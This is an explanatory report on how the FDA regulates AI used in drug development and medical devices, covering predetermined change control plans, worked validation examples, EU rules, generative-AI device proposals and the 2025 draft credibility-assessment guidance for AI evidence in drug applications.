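# Adaptive regulatory pathways for AI-designed drugs and digital biomarkers: what the FDA has proposed

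## How the FDA judges drugs, software and measurement tools

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Some machine-learning models, such as software that reads scans, are medical devices. Others help drug companies find molecules, choose trial participants, analyze results or run factories. The FDA developed its procedures for products that stay the same after approval, but developers can retrain a model every month. The agency has done much more to address this for devices than for drugs.

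The FDA can approve future changes to a medical device's AI model in advance, under a plan that it authorizes together with the device. Congress wrote that power into law in 2022. For drugs, the agency has so far only proposed how it would judge evidence from AI models, in a draft titled *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). AI-designed drugs, meaning those whose molecule machine-learning models largely generated or selected, follow the same approval pathway as other drugs. The drug center lists no separate pathway among the policies it collects in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and the agency's central AI hub, which the FDA (2026) updated on 16 November, still directs drug makers to that page.

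Recent FDA pages use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to make the change. The FDA (2026) has left its existing guidance in effect as written and says that the order creates no new requirements for companies.

AI is already common in drug submissions. The FDA's drug center counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. More recently, Gabriel Innes, an FDA official for data science and AI policy, told a workshop that the total since 2016 was above 1,000, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA officials*. Innes counted one application with machine-learning components in 2016 and 248 requests to begin human trials in 2024. Another official counted three submissions in 2018 and 170 in 2022, according to Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic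 submissions with AI/ML components*. The officials may not have counted the same categories, so the numbers don't form a consistent series, but submissions have clearly increased. We can learn little about AI-designed drugs from these counts, because companies mostly used the models to select patients, predict outcomes, model how a dose acts in the body and watch for safety problems after approval.

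### Which documents bind

Whether the FDA "has a rule" on something depends on the kind of document in question.

| Document | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binds companies and the FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Regulation | Has the force of law | Rules on reporting changes to an approved drug |
| Final guidance | Binds nobody, but FDA staff need a reason to depart from it | Guidance on change plans for AI devices (December 2024) |
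| Draft guidance | Binds nobody; the FDA wants comments and may rewrite it | Guidance on AI evidence for drugs (January 2025) |
| Request for information | Binds nobody; the FDA asks questions before it takes a view | A notice asking companies how a planned program should work |
| Press statement, interview or journal article | Binds nobody; the FDA may not use it to announce new expectations | A 2025 journal article on trials of cancer cell therapies |

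FDA guidance carries practical weight even though it is nonbinding. A company may always use another method that satisfies the law, but FDA employees may depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence", according to the statute's current text as reproduced by CustomsMobile. A company that follows final guidance can therefore reasonably expect a reviewer to accept its approach. Draft guidance provides less assurance, and the FDA marked its 2025 AI draft "Not for Implementation". Companies preparing AI evidence for a drug will still want to read it, because the agency has published nothing more definitive on the general question.

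The FDA published a discussion paper on AI in drug development in May 2023 and used the more than 800 comments it received to help write the 2025 draft.

The bottom row of the table came into dispute in 2026. Marty Makary, then commissioner, had set out new policies in medical journals, including one on trial designs for CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's engineered immune cells against cancer. *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* (Oyster, Weinman and Bushman, 2026), by three lawyers at Ropes & Gray, argued that this probably broke the law. The FDA's own regulation forbids it to use informal channels to first tell a broad audience about new expectations, and a major policy change normally requires a public draft and a comment period. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that in July, after Makary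 had left, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas told a member of Congress that two of the articles and a question-and-answer document on a voucher program were neither policy nor guidance. Any company that had redesigned a trial around one of those articles could not hold the agency to it. Diamantas no longer runs the agency, and Sara Brenner became acting commissioner again around the start of December, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

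Formal guidance is slow to produce. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy, estimated in BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that even the fastest guidance would take about a year, which she called "very slow" in the age of AI. The draft guidance on AI evidence dates from January 2025, and the drug center still described it as a draft in June 2026. Fakhouri saw no change in the FDA's policy on companies' use of AI after Makary's departure and expected none. Her doubts were about the agency's internal AI tools.

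*Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026) reports that M. Khair ElZarrad, who once led the drug center's medical policy office, argued at a conference that the FDA should write guidance about principles instead of a model's context of use. The context of use is the model's stated role and scope in answering one particular regulatory question. The FDA has one document based on principles, a set of ten that it published with the European Medicines Agency in January 2026. Principles probably go out of date more slowly, but they are less help to a company that needs to know how much testing its own model requires, which is the question the 2025 draft is meant to answer.

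The drug center's July 2026 agenda lists 85 planned guidance documents, including one on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The agenda does not commit the center to publishing any of them.

### Drugs, devices and tools

Three FDA centers do most of the work described here. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, including many biological drugs such as antibodies. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) handles medical devices.

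Legally, a device is a product with a medical purpose that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. Software, including an AI model, can meet that definition, depending on its intended use. For example, if a company sells hospitals a model that measures scarring in liver images to diagnose patients, the model is a device, and CDRH reviews it. If a drug company uses the same model to score images in its own trial, the scores become part of the evidence for the drug, and the drug's reviewers must decide whether to trust them. The two roles can overlap, and the FDA's 2025 draft does not address when a model counts as a device.

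The same model could also become a shared tool for developing drugs. CDER and CBER run programs to "qualify" such tools. Once a tool is qualified, any drug developer may rely on it within a stated context of use. AIM-NASH, an AI system for reading liver biopsies, is one example. Qualification is optional, because a company can instead justify its tool in its own application. Qualifying a tool does not show whether a particular drug works.

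ElZarrad called the separation between the device, biologic and drug divisions an "artificial divide". CDER set up an AI Council in 2024 to coordinate its own work, and the centers have jointly published how they plan to align their approaches. They still work under different statutes and procedures, which is largely why a device maker can get future model changes approved in advance while a drug company using a similar model has to use a different process.

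### Biomarkers and outcomes

Many of the tools that drug companies want to use are measurements from watches, phones and other sensors, which the FDA calls digital health technologies. People often call any such measurement a "digital biomarker", but regulators define the term more narrowly.

A biomarker is a measured indicator, such as blood pressure, of a biological or disease process or of the body's response to a treatment. A digital biomarker is one that comes from a digital health technology, such as a heart-rhythm pattern that a watch records. A clinical outcome assessment describes how a patient feels or functions. A pain diary on a phone is one example. A sensor's record of how well someone walks in daily life usually counts too, even though the patient reports nothing.

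The distinction between biomarkers and clinical outcome assessments affects what a company has to prove. An improvement in walking that patients notice is itself a benefit, but if a drug changes a heart-rhythm pattern, someone still has to show that the change predicts fewer strokes or a longer life. The FDA runs separate qualification programs for the two kinds of measure, so a developer has to determine early which one it has.

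### From molecule to marketing application

Drug development begins with discovery, when researchers pick a biological target and search for a molecule that acts on it. *Novel Drug and Biologic Development*, from the think tank American Action Forum, puts this stage at more than four years in some cases and about 30 percent of research cost. The FDA does not oversee discovery directly, but it eventually examines the molecule that results. The agency's 2025 draft excludes drug discovery, so under that proposal a company that uses AI to design a molecule does not have to establish the credibility of the design model.

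Researchers then run preclinical studies, in animals or in human cells and tissues, to learn how toxic the molecule is and how the body handles it. The company, or sponsor, next files an investigational new drug application (IND) containing the results, a trial protocol and manufacturing details. This is the FDA's first direct involvement. The IND takes effect without formal approval 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

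Human trials usually run in three phases, starting with small groups to help establish a safe dose and ending with large ones to test whether the treatment works. The trials can take eight or nine years and account for roughly two-thirds of research cost. The sponsor then submits a new drug application to CDER or, for a biological product, a biologics license application to CDER or CBER. The center has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and a standard review usually ends within ten months of filing. From 2015 to late 2025, the two centers approved just over 600 novel products and sent 157 letters refusing approval until the sponsor fixed stated deficiencies.

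AI can be used at every one of these stages, and the FDA's interest in it varies by stage. If a model ranks candidate molecules badly, the sponsor mostly wastes its own money, because later testing should expose a poor drug. But if a model wrongly classifies a trial participant as safe to go home after a dose, the error could directly injure that person.

### Why a changing model is a problem

All of this assumes that the product on sale is the one the company tested. A locked model fits this assumption because it gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately replaces it, so reviewers know that its test results describe the version in use. According to the 2025 draft, the FDA typically assesses AI evidence for drugs using locked data and the model's output at a given point in time. If a sponsor runs a model once on the results of a finished trial, later versions hardly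 matter.

A locked model can still become less accurate. Suppose a company trains a scan-reading model on images from one make of scanner, and its customers then switch to another make. The model's code has not changed, but its error rate may rise because the new images look different. This mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called data drift. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on newer images, but no regulator has reviewed the retrained model. It may do better on average but worse for some group of patients.

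The maker of a long-lived model can leave it alone and let drift reduce its accuracy, or update it and perhaps have to file a new submission with the regulator each time. Some models, which the FDA calls "self-evolving", adapt without human intervention, so even the maker has to find out what has changed. Among drug uses, the agency singles out manufacturing as one where such changes matter, because a model there may help control production for as long as the drug is on sale. The FDA's draft proposal is continued monitoring, with more oversight where a wrong output could do more harm.

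### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" causes confusion here because people use it for trials, for approvals and for software.

In an adaptive trial, the investigators change the design partway through, under rules they wrote before the trial began. They might drop a dose that is performing poorly, or recruit more patients after an interim look at the results. Statisticians can do this without AI. The FDA offers sponsors meetings to discuss such complex designs, where they can also raise plans to use AI in the trial.

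Adaptive approval means that a regulator allows a drug onto the market on limited evidence, or for a narrow group of patients, and confirms or widens the approval as more evidence comes in. The molecule itself stays the same. The nearest US equivalent is Accelerated Approval, under which the FDA can accept a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure such as tumor shrinkage, but the company must still run trials to confirm a real benefit. American Action Forum cites studies that found the FDA often failed to enforce this requirement.

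Adaptive software changes after the regulator has authorized it, and approving a change in advance means judging a version that does not yet exist. This problem arises with each update to an AI device that its maker retrains every few months. An AI-designed drug could win Accelerated Approval based on an adaptive trial without raising the problem, as long as no AI model is still involved in making or using the drug.

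## Pre-approved change plans for AI medical devices

The FDA can authorize future changes to a medical device by reviewing how the maker will produce them. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and the results a new version must reach. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker does not need a new submission to release a listed change that passes its tests.

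### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA proposed pre-approved change plans in an April 2019 discussion paper, with 18 questions for the public, and then held meetings on radiology software, patient trust and transparency. It began authorizing plans long before it had settled the policy, as early as 2020 according to a client alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

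Congress gave pre-approved change plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Makers of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval and normally have to file a supplement for a change that affects safety or effectiveness. Many other makers use a 510(k) notification, in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, its predicate. They normally need a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C, neither group has to make these filings if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. New kinds of device with no predicate can reach the market through a third route, De Novo classification, and the FDA authorizes plans for them under a different section of the act.

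Section 515C applies to devices with or without AI. A modified device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require a plan to include labeling, performance requirements and notification if the device does not work as intended. A company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later update. Otherwise, a version the FDA had not reviewed could become the standard for the next company's product.

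The FDA published draft guidance on change plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The final version stayed close to the draft, as Baumhardt (2025) noted in *Small Change*, but covered AI in general rather than only machine learning. It also added a section on version control, according to Al-Faruque (2024) in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*.

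The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August 2025. The agency seems to have reissued the guidance to remove references to Biden-era AI policy, a change that the consultancy The FDA Group (2025) reported in *RA/QA News Roll*. In the December version, for example, the agency had described the guidance as consistent with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the reissued text, lists the same three parts, the same limits and the same six example devices, on the same pages, and still includes representative data and measures against bias. A plan that a company wrote for the December version should therefore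 still fit.

The webinar in the FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024) covers a separate draft from August 2024 that would extend the recommendations to medical devices generally. The device center listed finalizing the draft among its priorities for 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from the changed device. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might retrain its model on new data to improve accuracy, or add inputs, such as images from another brand of scanner or the patient's age. It might also adapt the device for a particular group within the population the device already serves, once it has enough data on that group.

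The maker also states whether people or software will carry out the updates, whether all customers will get the same version, and how often updates will come. In principle, a plan can therefore cover a model that keeps learning while in use, or one that develops differently at each hospital. The FDA is cautious about automatic updates. It suggests that makers limit how far these can go and encourages them to discuss the matter with the agency before they file.

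The modification protocol, the second part, explains how the maker will produce, test and release each change. It deals with four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new cases and how it will decide the correct answer for each one, known as the reference standard. It must also keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. Test cases should generally come from different sites than the training cases.
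- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or signs of data drift.
- **Testing.** The maker chooses its measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version.
- **Release.** The maker explains how it will install the update, inform users, revise the labeling and monitor results, and whether it can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

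In the protocol, the maker should also commit to recording any failed test and withholding the change. The maker may repeat a test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

In the last part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, first separately and then in combination. Assessing the changes together can reveal problems that separate tests would miss. For example, a maker might test its model on scans from a new machine and on scans of children, but never on scans of children from the new machine.

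The FDA recommends that the labeling tell users about the plan, since an update may change the device's performance or the inputs it needs. It also wants public summaries to describe the planned changes and the tests, without revealing trade secrets.

### When a change still needs a new submission

A device changed under a plan must keep its intended use and, with few exceptions, its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the maker offers it. The FDA considers most changes to either too hard to assess in advance. It also warns that some changes may be unsuitable for any plan, and that a change it accepts for one device may be unacceptable for a riskier one. Minor changes that never required a submission also stay outside the plan, and the maker only has to document them.

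Before releasing a significant change, a manufacturer has to check that the plan lists the change and that the protocol was followed exactly. If either condition isn't met, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices, and four of them appear below.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | A claim that the monitor can predict instability before it begins |
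| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity after retraining, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |

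In the monitor example, the company retrains its model under the plan and finds that the new model can also predict trouble. It cannot advertise this without going back to the FDA. The ventilator example is stricter. The plan lists the change and the company departs only from the planned method, but it must still make a submission.

If a maker changes a device in a way that breaches its plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. A maker may leave its plan unused or file a new submission instead.

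Changes to the plan itself usually need a new submission as well. This keeps a company from lowering a pass mark after a model has missed it.

### A device packaged with a drug

Another of the FDA's examples is an imaging system sold in one package with an approved imaging drug. An AI model examines the images in real time and highlights possible cancers. Under the plan, the maker may speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level, so it can release a retrained model that works 20 percent faster. The maker needs a new submission for a model that uses data from patients outside the intended population, or for a version for use with a different dosing regimen.

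The guidance covers only the device part of a drug-device combination product, and only when the device is the leading part. If a software change affects the drug, the FDA encourages the maker to contact it early, and the device reviewers consult CDER or CBER. The drug remains subject to drug rules, under which the nearest counterpart to a PCCP is the comparability protocol for manufacturing changes.

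A PCCP can also complicate drug companies' use of other companies' devices. For instance, the maker of a wearable sensor could lawfully update its algorithm during a drug trial.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells software that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays, and its plan allows it to retrain the model on new images. Each new version must reach at least 90 percent sensitivity (the share of patients with a fracture that the software flags) and 85 percent specificity (the share of patients without a fracture that it does not flag) on a sealed test set of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a fracture.

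| Version | Fractures found (of 200) | Sensitivity | Healthy wrists cleared (of 800) | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 184 | 92% | 696 | 87% | On sale |
| Spring retraining | 188 | 94% | 688 | 86% | Passes |
| Autumn retraining | 192 | 96% | 664 | 83% | Fails |

The company can release the spring version without asking the FDA. It must withhold the autumn version, which finds the most fractures, because it raises 136 false alarms, compared with 104 for the authorized version. The plan does not let the company trade more false alarms for fewer missed fractures, even though some hospitals might accept that. The company therefore has to retrain the model again or file a new submission.

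The spring version is slightly less specific than the authorized one. If each version only had to come close to the previous one, small losses like this could add up over many updates. The fixed floors and the comparison with the original device guard against this.

The wording of a pass mark can also determine whether an update passes. With only 200 fractures in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 94 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 89.8 to 96.5 percent. If the plan required the whole interval to lie above the floor, the spring version would narrowly fail. The company would then need a larger test set or a better model.

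If the company tries twenty retrained models on the same 1,000 patients and releases the best one, part of that model's score will be due to luck. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about that data.

### A real update: Fibresolve

The company Imvaria has published the results of an update made under a pre-approved change plan. Its Fibresolve software analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors must distinguish this disease from more than 200 others, and when the scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications. The FDA authorized the first version of Fibresolve, along with its change plan, through the De Novo route in 2024.

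The first version uses CT images alone. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which adds a newer kind of image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. The software combines the new model's output with the old model's. If the extra information is missing, it falls back on the first version.

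The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centers, 83 of whom had the disease. Imvaria had not used these patients to train either version. Specialists had agreed on each diagnosis, with surgical tissue available in 94.7 percent of cases. Like the original, the new version had to show a sensitivity above 30 percent and a specificity above 80 percent. The low sensitivity floor is tolerable because doctors use Fibresolve as an aid before invasive testing, so a patient it misses should still go through the usual workup. The new version also had to be "non-inferior" to the old one, meaning the data had to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points on either measure.

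| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed. Across all 300 patients, the confidence intervals for its sensitivity and specificity were entirely above the floors, and it met the non-inferiority test on both measures. Imvaria intends the software for thin-slice scans.

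The results support the claim that the update did no great harm, but they do not establish that it helped. In the full group, version 2 correctly classified three more patients with the disease and three more without it, but the confidence intervals for both differences include zero. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases, so the added information did not improve detection of early disease, which is the hardest to see.

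The test reused the records of the same 300 people that had supported the original authorization, which come from collections that researchers assembled between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them allows a clean comparison of the two versions, but it cannot show whether the software has lost accuracy on today's scanners and patients. The paper also lists Imvaria as an author affiliation. That is normal under a PCCP, since the maker runs the tests and the FDA does not review the results before release.

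### Few makers use plans

In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a pre-approved change plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

They also checked what the public information on those 43 plans included. A list of modifications appeared for 90 percent, a modification protocol for 83 percent, a plan for notifying users for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. About seven in ten reported all four elements. Some plans may contain elements missing from the public record, because companies may keep trade secrets out of it. Still, for more than a quarter of these devices, a hospital could not learn from public documents everything the FDA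 recommends that makers disclose. Of the notification plans the researchers found, 70 percent relied on labeling or instructions for use, and 33 percent used messages in the software itself.

Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that the process is not closed to newcomers. The researchers did not find a cause for the low use and concluded that "unidentified barriers" remained.

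The 5.4 percent figure probably makes plans look less attractive than they are. Some makers may never intend a significant change, and the FDA issued its final guidance only near the end of the second of the three years studied. The count also leaves out plans that failed review. If a maker cannot resolve the FDA's concerns about a plan, the agency may authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The work and risk involved may also discourage makers. A maker has to design and defend tests for changes it may never make, and it risks enforcement if it later departs from them, while a company without a plan can file when it has a change to release. None of the published evidence shows how much each of these reasons matters.

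### Changes that nobody foresaw

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert et al., 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that plans cover only changes a maker can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate what they will need. Its authors are academics, a lawyer and an employee of the device maker Philips.

The objection is right about the rule, but it overstates how much a maker has to foresee. The maker needs to know what kind of change it will make and how it will test the result, but not what the retrained model will look like inside. That is enough to handle much ordinary data drift, such as the arrival of new scanners, provided the plan covers it. A plan can also go beyond retraining. Imvaria used one to add a new type of model and three new inputs to Fibresolve.

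The objection is also weak when a device gains a new purpose. A monitor that predicts a crisis needs different evidence from one that detects a crisis under way, and nurses will use its alarms differently. Most patients would presumably want someone to review that change before hospitals used it.

The objection is strongest when the maker overlooked or badly specified a useful change that keeps the device's purpose the same. The company with the ventilator software had planned the right improvement but could not use the reference standard it had promised. It now has to file as if it had no plan, and patients wait for the better version. Freyer and colleagues also point to systems that change without a fixed list of updates, such as diagnostic models that learn continuously and AI agents that consult changing databases. The FDA will consider automatic updates within set boundaries, but a maker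 cannot specify and test changes in advance if it cannot predict them. According to Freyer and colleagues, the experience of manufacturers in the United States and elsewhere shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

### The European rules

In the European Union, independent organizations called notified bodies assess devices above the lowest risk class. The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not yet provide for PCCPs. An update to an AI model may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and makers often leave the model unchanged once the device is on sale because of the cost.

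The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already allows predetermined change plans. But an AI device that needs a notified body generally has to satisfy both the AI Act and the device law, so the obstacle in the device law remains. The AI Act's requirements for these high-risk devices will not apply until August 2028, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

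The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to add PCCPs to the EU's device law. As in the United States, a maker would submit its plan with the device and could then make the listed changes without a new authorization. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but want the EU to specify the evidence and monitoring it will expect for changes outside a plan, and when such changes should trigger a reassessment.

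The Commission also wanted to end most of the double regulation by moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where its high-risk requirements would not apply directly. In the omnibus, Parliament and the member states instead kept devices where they are and allowed the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where the device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, and until then makers cannot be sure which requirements will overlap.

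The Commission proposed regulatory sandboxes for AI that adapts more freely. In a sandbox, makers and regulators test new methods together for a limited time. Regulators might learn how to handle a continuously learning model this way, but a sandbox is not a way to authorize products on a large scale.

European and American plans do not easily cover changes made by another company. Many newer medical products rely on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier, which may retrain it. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the product's clinical behavior can then change without any action by the hospital. The AI Act requires the model's supplier to give the medical company the information it needs to comply, but the medical company may be unable to force a supplier outside Europe to do so. Khan and Saeed recommend requiring that information in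 the purchase contract.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA faces the same problem with generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. By September 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 August 2026 its device center released a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change any policy. The agency left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

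The paper starts by sorting devices by risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it offers information, and at successively higher levels it directs someone to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second scale measures how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that scores a patient's future heart risk would rank lower on the first scale than one that tells the patient to go to an emergency room. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA to refine them. Covington notes that the agency has not explained how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk, or how the levels relate to existing device classes.

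Testing every possible conversation with a chatbot is impossible, so the FDA's device center is considering a "competency-based" review, inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. A maker would first run the device through standard test sets that measure clinical knowledge, safety behavior and other abilities, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this could mean running the device on past patients' data, or in a live clinic where its output does not affect care. Riskier devices might need a prospective clinical study.

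Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since device makers already verify and validate their products. A more serious criticism is that the FDA has not discussed how the maker of a generative device should set its acceptance criteria. That gap would also affect any PCCP for such a device. The wrist-fracture company could test against two numbers it had written down, but a company whose chatbot answers open-ended questions first has to decide what counts as a good enough answer.

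The device center lists PCCPs as one possible way to manage changes to generative devices. For other changes, it is considering controls ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorization before release. It also wants to know how makers should detect changes in a model that another company supplies. One of its ideas is a voluntary file in which the supplier gives the FDA confidential information about the model. Device makers could cite the file in their submissions without seeing its contents. The file would help reviewers understand the model that a maker started with, but it would not show later changes unless the supplier kept it current.

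The agency has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Makers might repeat the standard tests periodically or have clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz observes that the device center has endorsed this kind of tradeoff in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The tradeoff also depends on someone actually doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but said "that's not always happening".

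The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency says the responses will inform future guidance but has given no date for it. Its 2019 discussion paper on changing AI models took more than five years to become final guidance.

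## The 2025 draft guidance on AI evidence in drug applications

Drug reviewers usually encounter AI models as sources of evidence. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance proposes a method for deciding whether to trust a model used this way. The agency called the draft its first guidance on using AI to develop drugs and biological products.

The method, called a credibility assessment, has seven steps. Credibility means trust in a model's performance in one context of use, and the company has to establish it with evidence. A company that uses one model to choose a dose and later to predict side effects therefore has to do two assessments.

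The FDA based the first three steps on a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for physics-based models of medical devices, which use known physical laws. Much of the fourth step concerns data, probably because an AI model learns its rules from data instead.

### What the draft covers

The draft applies when a company uses AI to produce information that supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers human and animal drugs, including biological products. The FDA's definition of "regulatory decision" includes steps companies take themselves to comply with its rules, such as checking that a batch meets manufacturing standards. The draft's examples of AI use include reducing the number of animal studies, predicting how the body handles a dose, analyzing sensor data for trial endpoints and sorting reports of side effects.

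The first of the draft's two exclusions is drug discovery, because the FDA defines the drug life cycle for this purpose as starting with nonclinical testing. The exclusion depends on how a company uses a model, so the draft can cover one use of a model but not another. For example, the draft does not apply when a company uses a toxicity model to rank thousands of candidate molecules, but it does apply if the company later submits the model's predictions in place of an animal study.

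The second exclusion is AI that only makes a company more efficient, for example by managing workflows, allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission. It applies only if the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. A tool that polishes the wording of a report is therefore excluded, but one that copies lab values from patient records into the trial database is probably covered by the draft because its mistakes could change the results. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

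### From a question to a risk rating

In the first step, the company states the question that the model will help to answer. The FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, the sponsor kept every participant in the clinic for 24 hours after dosing, and the results showed that some had been at low risk. The sponsor now wants a model to identify which participants in its next trial are at low enough risk for staff to send home and monitor as outpatients.

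Drug B is an injection sold in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants to use a camera system with an AI model to check whether every vial meets the specification for fill volume.

In the second step, the company defines the context of use by describing what the model will do and what other information will help answer the question. Drug A's model sorts participants into high-risk and low-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and lab results, and nothing else determines who goes home. Drug B's model looks for deviations in images of the vials, but staff also measure the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the manufacturer does not release a batch on the model's output alone.

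The third step is to assess model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong answer would be. The company rates the two independently, so how it uses the model doesn't affect the consequence rating.

Drug A's model has high influence because its output alone determines who stays in the clinic. The consequence of an error is also high, because a patient wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high. The consequence is also high for Drug B, because staff may be unable to draw the labeled amount from an underfilled vial, or may pool several vials to get one dose, and either could lead to a medication error. But the sample measurements make the model's influence low, so the FDA rates the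 model risk as medium.

| Case | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, as proposed | High | High | High |
| Drug A, if doctors also assess each participant before discharge | Lower | High | Probably medium |
| Drug B, as proposed | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B, without the sample measurements | High | High | Probably high |

The FDA rated the two proposals itself, and the ratings for the variants follow from its reasoning. A company can lower model risk by adding other evidence, but this reduces only the model's influence on the decision. Sending the wrong person home is just as dangerous when a doctor has agreed to it. The extra evidence must also be able to change the decision. If the doctors in the Drug A trial nearly always followed the model's suggestion, its influence would still be high.

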